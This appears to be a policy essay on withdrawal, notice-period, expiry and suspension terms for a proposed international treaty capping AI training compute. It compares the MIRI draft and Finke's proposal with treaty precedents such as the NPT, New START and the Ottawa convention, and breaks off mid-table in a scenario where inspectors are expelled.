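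After ratification, owners would have 120 days to move large chip clusters into monitored facilities. If ratification took as long as it did for the Paris Agreement, the total wait would be 316 days, during which a fixed cap would effectively loosen by a factor of about 2.6. Scher and colleagues warn that delay also makes verification harder, since chips may spread to more places and more capable models would be harder to monitor. They want governments to have measures ready before a crisis, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines were before Chernobyl.

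Under Article XIV, the Executive Council can amend the agreement for every member by consensus. Because the Council has only two members, the United States and China could change the agreement very quickly, while an amendment to the AI convention would need acceptance from every party. The arrangement is legal, because states may agree in advance to be bound by later changes. The UN Charter has a milder version, in which an amendment binds all members once two-thirds of them have ratified it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council.

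Other governments may find this hard to accept. Japan, for example, could ratify an agreement that limits training, and two foreign governments could extend it to robotics research a year later. Japan's parliament would have no vote on the change, and Japan would have no seat on the Council. The US Senate might also object, because a president could accept far-reaching amendments through the American seat without going back to the Senate. Senators could make their approval of the agreement conditional on seeing major amendments first, but the United States could then no longer agree to those amendments quickly.

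A better arrangement might follow the Montreal Protocol's distinction. The Council could change numbers, such as the FLOP threshold and the size of a monitored cluster, for everyone immediately. Amendments that created new kinds of duty would bind other members only after they had accepted them, or after a few months without an objection from them. Treating silence as acceptance is faster, but it has the same democratic weakness as the health regulations.

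Scher and colleagues propose a staged plan that slowly builds up to the full agreement, which they don't expect governments to adopt all at once. The faster legal methods would suit such a plan well. The two presidents could begin with a public commitment to pause the largest training runs and exchange information about their data centres. An executive agreement could then give inspectors access to a few sites, which would test the inspection methods before anyone relied on them. Meanwhile, the Senate and the Standing Committee could consider the full treaty with better evidence of whether the other side kept its promises.

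Governments might stop at an early stage. A pause without inspections might satisfy the public while secret training continued, and every month spent on it would loosen the eventual cap. Fixed dates would help. For example, the first pause could expire after 90 days unless inspectors had entered an agreed number of data centres in both countries. If either government delayed the inspections, both would be free to resume training, so the deadline would put pressure only on a government that valued the pause.

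## Withdrawal clauses, notice periods and expiry dates

Most treaties let a member leave if it gives notice, usually between three months and a year in advance. Among the AI texts, the Council of Europe's convention requires three to four months, Finke proposes four, and the MIRI draft requires 12. A government that fears a rival outside the agreement will want to leave quickly, but the remaining members will want a long warning. Negotiators can also plan for the agreement to end on a fixed date or once AI development is safe enough. If they choose the safety condition, they have to settle what happens when members can't agree that it has been met.

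### Why governments want a way out, and why others fear it

A government that accepts a cap on training can't know how dangerous larger models will be or whether its rivals will cheat. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy against such surprises. A state that can leave if the agreement turns out badly is more willing to join and may accept stricter limits.

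A withdrawal clause also makes each member's promises less reliable to the others. China has little reason to shut down a data centre this year if the United States may leave next year. A government can use the threat of leaving to win concessions. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined. This threat would be much stronger in the MIRI draft's two-member Council, since the agreement could hardly survive without either country.

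A notice period reduces the fear of sudden departures. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, link relatively long notice periods to greater willingness to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that states are more willing because each knows it can leave if circumstances change and that the others can't leave overnight. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because states that already intend to stay are more likely to accept a long notice period.

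Making a treaty very hard to leave may not keep a state compliant. A government that wants to exceed a training cap and can't leave may secretly break the treaty instead, and the other members would then not get the warning that a lawful, public withdrawal gives.

In the United States, leaving a treaty is easier than joining one. Joining requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, but Helfer reports the conventional view that a president can withdraw without Congress's approval. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without either the same Senate vote or an act of Congress. Senators could demand the same restriction for an AI treaty, though no court has tested whether such a law is constitutional.

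Withdrawals from treaties are uncommon but not rare. Helfer counted 1,547 from multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. Only 3.5% of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member to withdrawal, so several states must have left the same few treaties. That fits MIRI's worry that one departure from an AI agreement would set off others. But many withdrawals are routine, such as when a government drops an old labour convention on ratifying its replacement, so we can't tell from these figures how likely a great power would be to leave an agreement that caps AI training.

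### When a treaty has no exit clause

A political arrangement such as the US–China incident channel needs no exit clause, because either government can stop using it at any time. For treaties, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state can't leave on its own under Article 56 unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that relies on either exception must give at least 12 months' notice.

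If an AI treaty had no withdrawal clause, both sides of a dispute over leaving it could find support in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States could argue that arms control treaties almost always let members leave, so the negotiators must have assumed such a right. China could reply that negotiators who knew this and still left out the clause must have meant to prevent withdrawal. Helfer notes that lawyers still disagree about which kinds of treaty imply a right to leave and what evidence is enough to prove it. A sentence in the treaty saying whether members may withdraw would avoid this dispute.

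States under enough pressure have left international organizations even when no clause allowed it. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies had earlier left the World Health Organization. Helfer found that such states usually returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only stopped participating. The parties to an AI agreement could not treat an absence so lightly, because the absent state could train a prohibited model.

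Under Article 62, a party can also withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke suggests that one likely case is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

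That argument would probably fail. Negotiators who had read Finke's paper or the MIRI draft could hardly claim not to have foreseen an outside rival. The rival would increase the disadvantage of obeying the cap, but the obligation itself, to train nothing above a certain size, would stay the same. The International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty on this ground. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a dam project with Czechoslovakia, partly because the changes Hungary cited were not completely unforeseen. A state that relies on Article 62 must also notify the other parties and normally give them three months to object, so this route would be little faster than an ordinary withdrawal clause.

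### Who decides whether events are extraordinary

Arms control treaties usually set a condition for leaving. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Later treaties copied this wording almost unchanged, and Article XV of the MIRI draft does the same.

The words "if it decides" mean that the withdrawing state alone judges whether the events are extraordinary, relate to the treaty and threaten its supreme interests. Other members can call the reasons a pretext, but they have no right to stop the withdrawal.

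The condition can still be useful if the state has to explain why it is leaving. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention require a withdrawing state to send a written statement of the events to the other members and the UN Security Council. Under the MIRI draft, a state only has to notify the Coalition Technical Body, so the United States could leave without telling China what had gone wrong. An explanation might reveal a problem that the members could solve during the notice period, for example by sending inspectors to a suspected data centre.

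Evidence that another member was hiding a training run would probably meet the test. A recession that a government blamed on the cap would be a much weaker reason, though nobody could overrule the government's claim. If researchers found a reliable way to build superintelligence safely, the cap would be unnecessary, but a member could hardly invoke the clause by describing the discovery as a threat to its supreme interests.

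Members of an AI agreement could at least agree to meet before a withdrawal takes effect. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows surveillance flights over members' territory, requires a conference 30 to 60 days after a state gives notice of withdrawal. An AI agreement could require one within a week.

### Notice periods in the AI texts and older treaties

The three AI texts give very different exit rights:

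| | Council of Europe convention | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| Reason for leaving | None needed | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 3 to 4 months | 12 months | 4 months |

Article 35 of the Council of Europe convention lets a party withdraw at any time. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period, so a notice received on 15 December would take effect on 1 April. Such easy terms make sense for this convention because a state that left would escape some duties to protect human rights but would not gain a military advantage over the remaining members.

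Treaties on weapons and the environment are better precedents for a training cap. The periods below come from the treaties, with the figures in Finke's appendix for comparison.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Reason needed | Finke's figure for notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party gives notice | 2 years | No | 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | Yes | 6 months |
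| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes | None given |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Yes | 3 months |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, extendable by 5 at a time | 6 months | Yes | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days | Yes | Not covered |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | 3 months | Yes | 3 months |
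| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | Yes | 12 months |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | No end date | 1 year, after 4 years of membership | No | Same |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after 4 years under its limits | No | Same |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after 3 years of membership | No | Same |

Finke's figures are mostly right, but Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, not six, so the four months Finke recommends would be slightly longer than the treaty's period. The appendix also gives the Washington Naval Treaty's minimum duration as both 14 and 24 years. The treaty ran until 31 December 1936, just under 15 years after governments signed it, and Japan gave the required notice in December 1934. These errors do not affect the recommendation, which Finke derives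 from data centre construction times.

Most of the arms control treaties have shorter notice periods than the environmental ones, probably because a government that feels threatened wants to be free to rearm quickly. The environmental treaties also prevent members from leaving in the first few years. A founding member could not leave the Paris Agreement until four years after it took effect. An AI agreement could use such a rule to give inspectors time to get started, but a member then couldn't leave early if the inspections didn't work.

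The 2017 nuclear ban also provides that if a withdrawing state is in an armed conflict when its 12 months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The same rule in an AI agreement would prevent a state at war from leaving to develop new weapons, although a state fighting for its survival would be the least likely to obey it.

### Where Finke's four months come from

Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which an outsider has bought enough chips and is starting to build a data centre. A member can stay ahead only if its notice period is no longer than the time the outsider needs to finish its preparations.

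Finke does not give a formula, but the argument amounts to this:

*D* + *N* + *R* ≤ *B* + *T*

Here *D* is the time the member takes to detect the construction and give notice, *N* is the notice period and *R* is the time the member needs for its own training run. The outsider needs *B* to build the data centre and *T* to train its model. If the member detects the construction and gives notice immediately (*D* = 0) and both runs take equally long (*R* = *T*), the notice period can be no longer than the construction time. The fastest completed build took about four months, so Finke recommends a notice period of four months.

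The result changes considerably with the assumptions. In every row below, the two training runs take equally long.

| Situation | Construction time | Delay before giving notice | Longest notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's case | 4 months | None | 4 months |
| Members notice halfway through | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Construction becomes twice as fast | 2 months | None | 2 months |
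| The outsider already has chips in a working data centre | None | None | None |
| The outsider builds a gigawatt site at the fastest planned speed | 12 months | None | 12 months |
| Members see the chip orders 6 months before construction | 4 months | 6 months early | 10 months |

The fourth row shows a serious problem with a strict cap. Ten thousand H100s in an existing building could pass the MIRI draft's limit in about three days, so no practical notice period would be short enough. Finke's reasoning works better with a high limit that requires a large new data centre. The last row suggests that tracking chip sales could help members more than a shorter notice period, because it would give them more time whether or not they chose to leave.

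The assumption that both runs take equally long may also be wrong. A member that had obeyed the cap might need extra months to collect data and test its code. But an outsider whose training methods were a year out of date would need about three times as much computation to produce an equally capable model, at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite. It is unclear which difference would be larger.

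A more basic limitation is that the calculation covers only the member that wants to leave. The notice period may be most of the warning the other members get. If the United States left with 100,000 H100s ready, it could pass the MIRI draft's limit about seven hours after its obligations ended. By then, China would have had four months to prepare under Finke's proposal, or a year under the MIRI draft.

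The agreement could instead have two notice periods: 12 months normally, and one month if the technical body confirms that an outsider is building a data centre large enough to exceed the limit. Members might disagree about the evidence, but a state that wanted to leave for another reason would still have to give 12 months' notice. The members could also raise the limit for everyone until the danger had passed, so that nobody had to leave to keep up with the outsider.

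Finke also compares the four-month notice period with those in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. It falls at the 28th percentile, so nearly three-quarters of the periods were longer. Four months would therefore not be unusually short, but a notice period that is typical of other agreements is not necessarily safe for AI.

### Whether an agreement needs a withdrawal clause at all

Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties.

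The naval treaty is a weak precedent for a permanent ban on leaving and better evidence for a fixed period without withdrawal. It prevented members from leaving before the end of 1936, but after that any member could end the treaty for everyone, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. Omitting the withdrawal clause would also bring back the uncertainty of Article 56, so negotiators who wanted no exit would have to write an explicit ban. Helfer notes that such bans are uncommon.

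A member might also want to leave for reasons unrelated to an outside rival. The United States might stop trusting inspections in China, or a new government might think that the danger from AI had been exaggerated. An agreement with no exit clause might be acceptable if it were short, because a dissatisfied government would only have to wait a few years for it to expire. If it had no expiry date either, each government that joined would be committing all its successors.

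### The objection to the MIRI terms

The MIRI draft allows withdrawal but makes it very unattractive. Scher and colleagues want barriers to leaving because if one country left to build superintelligence, others might follow. They chose a 12-month notice period to allow time to make sure the departing state could not build dangerous AI, including by removing or disabling its large chip clusters. A member could therefore not use withdrawal to stay ahead of an outsider, the use Finke imagines, because it would have to give up the necessary hardware.

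They also describe stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. The members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

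These measures would make it much harder to leave an agreement and start training immediately, but they would create new dangers. China might use a shutdown switch during a dispute over Taiwan, or a hacker might learn to operate it. Permits that expire would be somewhat safer, because the chips would stop gradually and members would have time to correct a mistake, but a country could still refuse to renew them for reasons unrelated to AI. Data centres in a third country would depend on a government that either great power could threaten.

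In an online discussion of the draft, one reader asked why any superpower would give a body power that it could never take back. The reader noted that the Soviet Union had rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War, and doubted that today's United States would be more willing. A member of the MIRI team that wrote the draft replied that the withdrawal terms would need a lot of negotiation, that the team had no particular expertise in them, and that he had little confidence in the specific terms proposed.

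He also argued that the alternatives would be unappealing if world leaders were worried enough about superintelligence. A member could use AI chips to run existing models, whereas a country outside the agreement might be unable to buy chips or might face sabotage. This could persuade a small country that imports its chips, but it is less persuasive for the United States and China, which would lead the enforcement and which no coalition could easily cut off. The reader also suggested that the United States might see a Chinese proposal as an attempt to slow it down.

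His answer therefore depends on both governments fearing superintelligence more than they fear each other. If they did, they might accept severe exit terms, but they would also have less reason to leave. Less frightened governments would probably insist on a shorter notice period and the right to keep their chips.

### Ending the agreement as planned

A withdrawal clause applies when a member wants to leave early. The agreement may also need a way to end, or to loosen its limits, once it has served its purpose, which Scher and colleagues expect could take decades. They suggest several possible conditions for ending or loosening it, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI development project under global monitoring. Governments might also want progress on unemployment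 or the concentration of power.

Article XV has none of these conditions and provides only that the agreement has unlimited duration. The members would hold a review conference every three years, but permanently loosening the limits would still require consensus in the Executive Council, so any Council member could block it. This veto is the safer default, but it could push a country to withdraw if that country thought the limits were no longer needed.

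Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties have not accepted the conditions after five years, the agreement ends unless they agree to extend it by two years. This default is much riskier than the MIRI draft's, because a government that wants to resume training can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke mentions letting a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions, which would help if no single government in the group had a veto.

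A fixed cap would also become less effective over five years. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run at 10^24 FLOP would by the end produce a model that had required 243 times as much computation at the start, or about 24 times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Restrictions on research could slow the gain, but the members would probably still have to lower the cap well before the agreement ended.

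To compare possible ways of ending the limits, Finke grades them on four qualities:

- Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have actually fallen, even when companies try to manipulate it.
- Sovereignty is how much freedom the condition leaves each state.
- Verifiability is how clearly members can tell that someone has met the condition.
- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

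| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
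| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important quality, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades are one researcher's judgement and not entirely consistent, since Finke rates precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. Even so, the order of importance affects the result. If low, medium and high count as one, two and three points, a fixed time limit scores best when all four qualities count equally. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, progress in preparedness scores clearly best. Finke proposes combining the two, with a time limit that gives members time to define how much progress is enough.

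That definition will be difficult to write. In Finke's example, testers attacked a safeguard against misuse for about 3,000 hours, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A condition based on the first test would have loosened the limits too early. A panel of experts could use broader evidence, but governments might disagree with the panel about how much risk to accept.

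Counting incidents would be simpler, but a government or company that wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident deliberately. A period without incidents under a strict cap is also weak evidence that larger models are safe. A global AI project would give members more control over development, but any country whose participation was essential could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

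A fixed date is the easiest condition to verify, though companies could spend the last year stockpiling chips and preparing large training runs. The date could also pass before governments had agreed on a replacement, as happened with New START. The United States and Russia extended that treaty in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire, and its terms allowed no further extension. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe its main limits for another year, but the two governments reached no agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, without either government having to give notice or name an extraordinary event. Its expiry left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals with no treaty limits.

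The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a safer arrangement. After 25 years, its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Ending it was not an option, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could hold a similar conference after five years, at which members decided only how long to continue and whether to adjust the cap. A great power might dislike the risk of losing such a vote, but it could still withdraw.

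## What happens after a state gives notice, suspends or leaves

A state that announces its departure from a treaty remains a member until its notice period ends, so it must keep obeying the limits and admitting inspectors. Afterward it is normally free to do what the treaty prohibited. The much harsher MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters before it leaves, and allows other members to act against it later if it tries to build superintelligence.

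Some governments have waited out the notice period before leaving arms treaties, but others have stopped cooperating first and argued about the law afterward. An AI agreement could hardly survive the second kind of exit without preparation, because a state with 100,000 H100 chips could exceed the draft agreement's training limit about seven hours after expelling inspectors.

### What a departing state must give up

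Article XV of the MIRI draft requires a departing state to use its 12-month notice period to help the technical body and the Council members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. The state must move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents out of its territory and into the control of parties the Executive Council approves, or make the chips permanently inoperable. The same applies to advanced chip-making equipment. These hardware limits are tighter than those for members, which may run permitted models on large clusters in monitored facilities.

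Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in older treaties. By comparison, a state withdrawing from the Chemical Weapons Convention is free of its ban on making chemical weapons after 90 days.

Removing the chips looks feasible. A typical server holds eight H100s and weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes. Workers would have to remove 34 servers a day for a year. But a small fraction of the chips could still complete a prohibited training run quickly. With 90% gone, the remaining 10,000 could pass the limit in three days. With 99% gone, the last 1,000 would need about a month, and the last 100 would need nearly ten months. The draft sets no timetable within the notice period, so a state could keep almost all its chips until the final weeks. Requiring the state to switch off most of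 its chips early and ship them out later would be safer, although it would interrupt permitted services sooner.

Chip-making equipment is a harder problem. A single company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). If the Netherlands left, the other members would have to choose between enforcing Article XV and protecting their own supply of chips for phones, cars and other products.

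The approval rule would also let the United States veto every proposed destination for its chips, because it would keep its Council seat during its own notice period and the Council decides by consensus. It could still destroy the chips without approval, but a government that wanted to keep them could use the lack of an approved destination as an excuse for delay. The version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website avoids this problem by leaving the approval to its international agency.

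Article XV does not mention model weights, which a departing state could keep, or clusters that its companies own abroad. It also does not mention confidential information. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, so if either left, it would keep detailed information about the other's data centres.

### Whether this is a real right to leave

After 12 months the state is no longer a party. It can refuse inspections and stop enforcing the agreement's research restrictions at home. However, it has no large clusters, and under Article XV it remains subject to Protective Actions, up to military strikes, if credible evidence shows that it is working toward superintelligence. The UN Charter's limits on force would still apply. Scher and colleagues say the members would regard a state that leaves as having given up its right to AI infrastructure. The right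 to withdraw is therefore of little practical use to a government that wants to train larger models, but more useful to one that has few chips and dislikes the inspections or the cost.

The draft's main incentive to comply is the threat of Protective Actions, which it says cooperation helps a departing state avoid. However, Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and neither the United States nor China would be easier to pressure.

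Losing access to new chips would be a more ordinary penalty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could accumulate large numbers of the most advanced chips only if they accepted and complied with safeguards. A country that left would have to rely on ageing hardware, though this would matter less to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

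Members could also reduce what the state loses by complying. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them cost roughly $3.1 billion. A coalition of rich states could afford to pay that in compensation. Members could instead let the state keep chips that are hard to use for large-scale training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange during training. The state could then keep hospital and office services running, though somebody would have to keep checking the connections. One group of 128 H100s could still pass the MIRI limit in about seven and a half months, so the groups would need to be smaller or the checks frequent.

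A great power's decision would depend more on what it expected to win. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two rivals who can either keep an agreement or race. A simplified version gives the existing balance of power a value of 1 and winning the race a value of *V*. The first state to leave wins with probability *q*, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, leaving pays only when:

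(1 − *c*) × *q* × *V* > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times the existing balance (*V* = 1.5) and the chance of winning is 75% (*q* = 75%), staying is better once the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 11%. Aarne and Petrie similarly find that a perceived risk of around 10% could be enough. If winning is worth twice the existing balance and the chance of winning is the same, the risk has to exceed 33%. A government that thought it could live with losing would prefer to stay only if it saw an even higher risk.

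The model also shows how Article XV could deter a state from leaving. If handing over the chips reduced a departing state's chance of winning to 50%, the state would not gain by leaving at *V* = 1.5, even with no risk of catastrophe. But this only deters a state that expects to have to hand them over.

### Chips held abroad or under shared control

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for keeping chips in third countries, an option that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia that December, so it could not quickly turn that stock into bomb material if it left the deal.

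Chips are more tempting to seize because the host can use them. A country that seized 100,000 H100s would become a major AI power. Spreading the chips across several hosts would reduce this danger but require more inspectors. Governments have also become warier of keeping assets abroad since Western countries froze around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Keeping chips abroad seems plausible for a medium-sized state that already rents most of its computing power. The United States and China would probably not accept it for the chips their armed forces and largest companies depend on.

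Finke mentions a different arrangement, in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt it by withholding a key. Aarne and Petrie explain how this might work. Each AI chip would have a secure processor that checks what the chip is doing and blocks prohibited work, such as training above a set limit. The processor would accept new rules only if all the approving states had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and the chip would then lock or allow only small computations.

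A state could not escape these rules by announcing that it had left, because it could not rewrite them alone. A country with its own chip factories could start making unrestricted chips, but that would take time and give the other states a chance to react.

The expiry date would let one state lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign until it got what it wanted. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the approving states, or perhaps a single one, extend the existing rules. In an agreement between two countries, a majority means both, so only the single-signature version solves the problem. That version would also allow a fairly good exit, because a departing state could keep its chips and its permitted services by extending the rules, and the training cap would stay in force on those chips. The other members would lose only the ability to tighten that cap.

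This assumes that nobody can break into the secure processor. If one state secretly found a way, it could unlock its own chips while everyone else's stayed locked. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable, since the other side could respond to a departure immediately by dropping its own limits. They would change their minds if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025. A state that passed the MIRI limit in seven hours would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

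The technology is also unfinished. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found simpler kill switches in four of the eight proposals they reviewed. They also point out that an operator can cut power to a whole data centre from one place, but an operator in the departing state will probably follow its government's orders.

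### When a state may suspend a treaty, and what survives its departure

Suspension stops the performance of a treaty without ending membership. It tempts a government in a hurry because it seems to avoid the notice period. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows it in only a few cases:

- Under Article 57, a state may suspend if the treaty allows it or all the parties consent.
- Under Article 58, some parties may suspend a treaty among themselves if the treaty doesn't forbid this and they neither harm the others' rights nor defeat the treaty's purpose.
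- Under Article 59, a later treaty between the same parties may suspend an earlier one.
- Under Article 60, parties may suspend in response to a material breach, which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose.

The MIRI draft has no suspension clause, so Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would matter most. In a treaty between two countries, either may suspend the treaty if the other commits a material breach. In a larger treaty, the other parties can suspend it toward the violator by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can do so on its own. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any party other than the violator can suspend its own obligations toward all parties. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example. A cap on AI training would probably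 qualify too, so one hidden training run could allow every other member to suspend its compliance with the cap.

Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that wants to suspend a treaty to notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months for objections. The wait can be shorter in cases of "special urgency", which a state could plausibly invoke if another had just expelled inspectors. The United States has never ratified the Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

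A state that leaves has no future duties under the treaty but remains liable for what it did as a member. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves rights and obligations that arose before the exit, unless the treaty provides otherwise. In 2009, the UN Security Council likewise affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty committed before it left. If a state trained a prohibited AI model during its notice period, it could still owe the other members a remedy after leaving.

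It is less clear what happens if the state has removed only half its chips when the year ends. The other members would argue that the duty to remove the rest had already arisen, and the state would reply that it was no longer bound by Article XV. The agreement could settle this by requiring removal and inspection to continue until the technical body certifies that they are complete.

### Withdrawals and suspensions under four treaties

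| State and treaty | Announcement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 12 March 1993 | Halted on 11 June 1993, a day before it was due |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 10 January 2003 | Disputed |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| Russia, New START (suspension) | 21 February 2023 | Immediate in practice, disputed in law |
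| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland, Ottawa convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland, Ottawa convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine, Ottawa convention (suspension) | July 2025 | Disputed |

North Korea first gave notice after international inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. The three-month notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate, as supporters of such periods hope, and North Korea halted its withdrawal after talks with the United States.

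Ten years later North Korea used the same notice to leave almost overnight. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Finke reports that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, and that some states, including the United States, consider North Korea to be violating the treaty. The dispute had little practical effect because the inspectors had already gone. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within days. An AI agreement could at least require a state that halts its withdrawal to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

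The United States followed the required procedure when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush said the treaty "hinders our government's ability" to protect Americans from terrorists and rogue states, so the danger he named came mainly from outside the treaty. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute its validity. The United States used the notice period to prepare and broke ground on missile silos in Alaska two days after its obligations ended. On 14 June 2002, the day after the exit took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another nuclear treaty. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal. Even an orderly exit can lead a rival to drop its own limits, sometimes years later.

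Russia suspended New START, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty. Suspension was much faster than withdrawal, which would have taken three months. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and inspections, which had paused during the pandemic, did not resume. Russia said it would still respect the limits on warheads and launchers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and by June 2023 it had responded by withholding most of its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas.

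A promise to stay within the limits without inspections had some value for nuclear weapons, because satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines. It would be worth much less for AI, because a government could claim to respect the training cap while breaking it with the same chips, in the same building, that it uses for permitted work.

The departures from the Ottawa convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, are the clearest case of states imitating one another. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, and Finland followed two weeks later. All five border Russia, which never joined. They gave the required six months' notice, and acting together probably reduced the diplomatic damage to each. But they could not use mines immediately after leaving. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015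 and had to obtain new ones. A member of an AI agreement that had actually given up its chips would face a similar delay.

Ukraine was in a different position, because the convention delays a withdrawal until any armed conflict involving the departing state is over. Ukraine therefore told the UN it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension. Several members objected, but they had no practical way to make a country under invasion comply. The wartime rule seems to have changed the legal form of Ukraine's departure more than it changed what Ukraine did.

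### If inspectors are expelled on the first day

Suppose a member outside the Executive Council has 100,000 H100-equivalents in one monitored data centre. It gives 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and the same day its police escort the inspectors out. The notice may be valid, but expelling the inspectors breaks the agreement, because the state is still a member during the notice period. The MIRI draft also requires the owner to power off chips whose use the technical body cannot verify.

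If the training code was ready, the state could pass the draft's limit that evening. The ordinary procedures are too slow to prevent this, since the state would have 36 hours just to acknowledge a question. The other members would have to assume that a prohibited model might already exist. They would still have good reason to hurry, because the site could perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day at 40% utilization:

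| Time since the expulsion | Largest possible training run | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 10^24 FLOP | Demand that the site power off, watch it from above, and stop chip shipments and cloud access |
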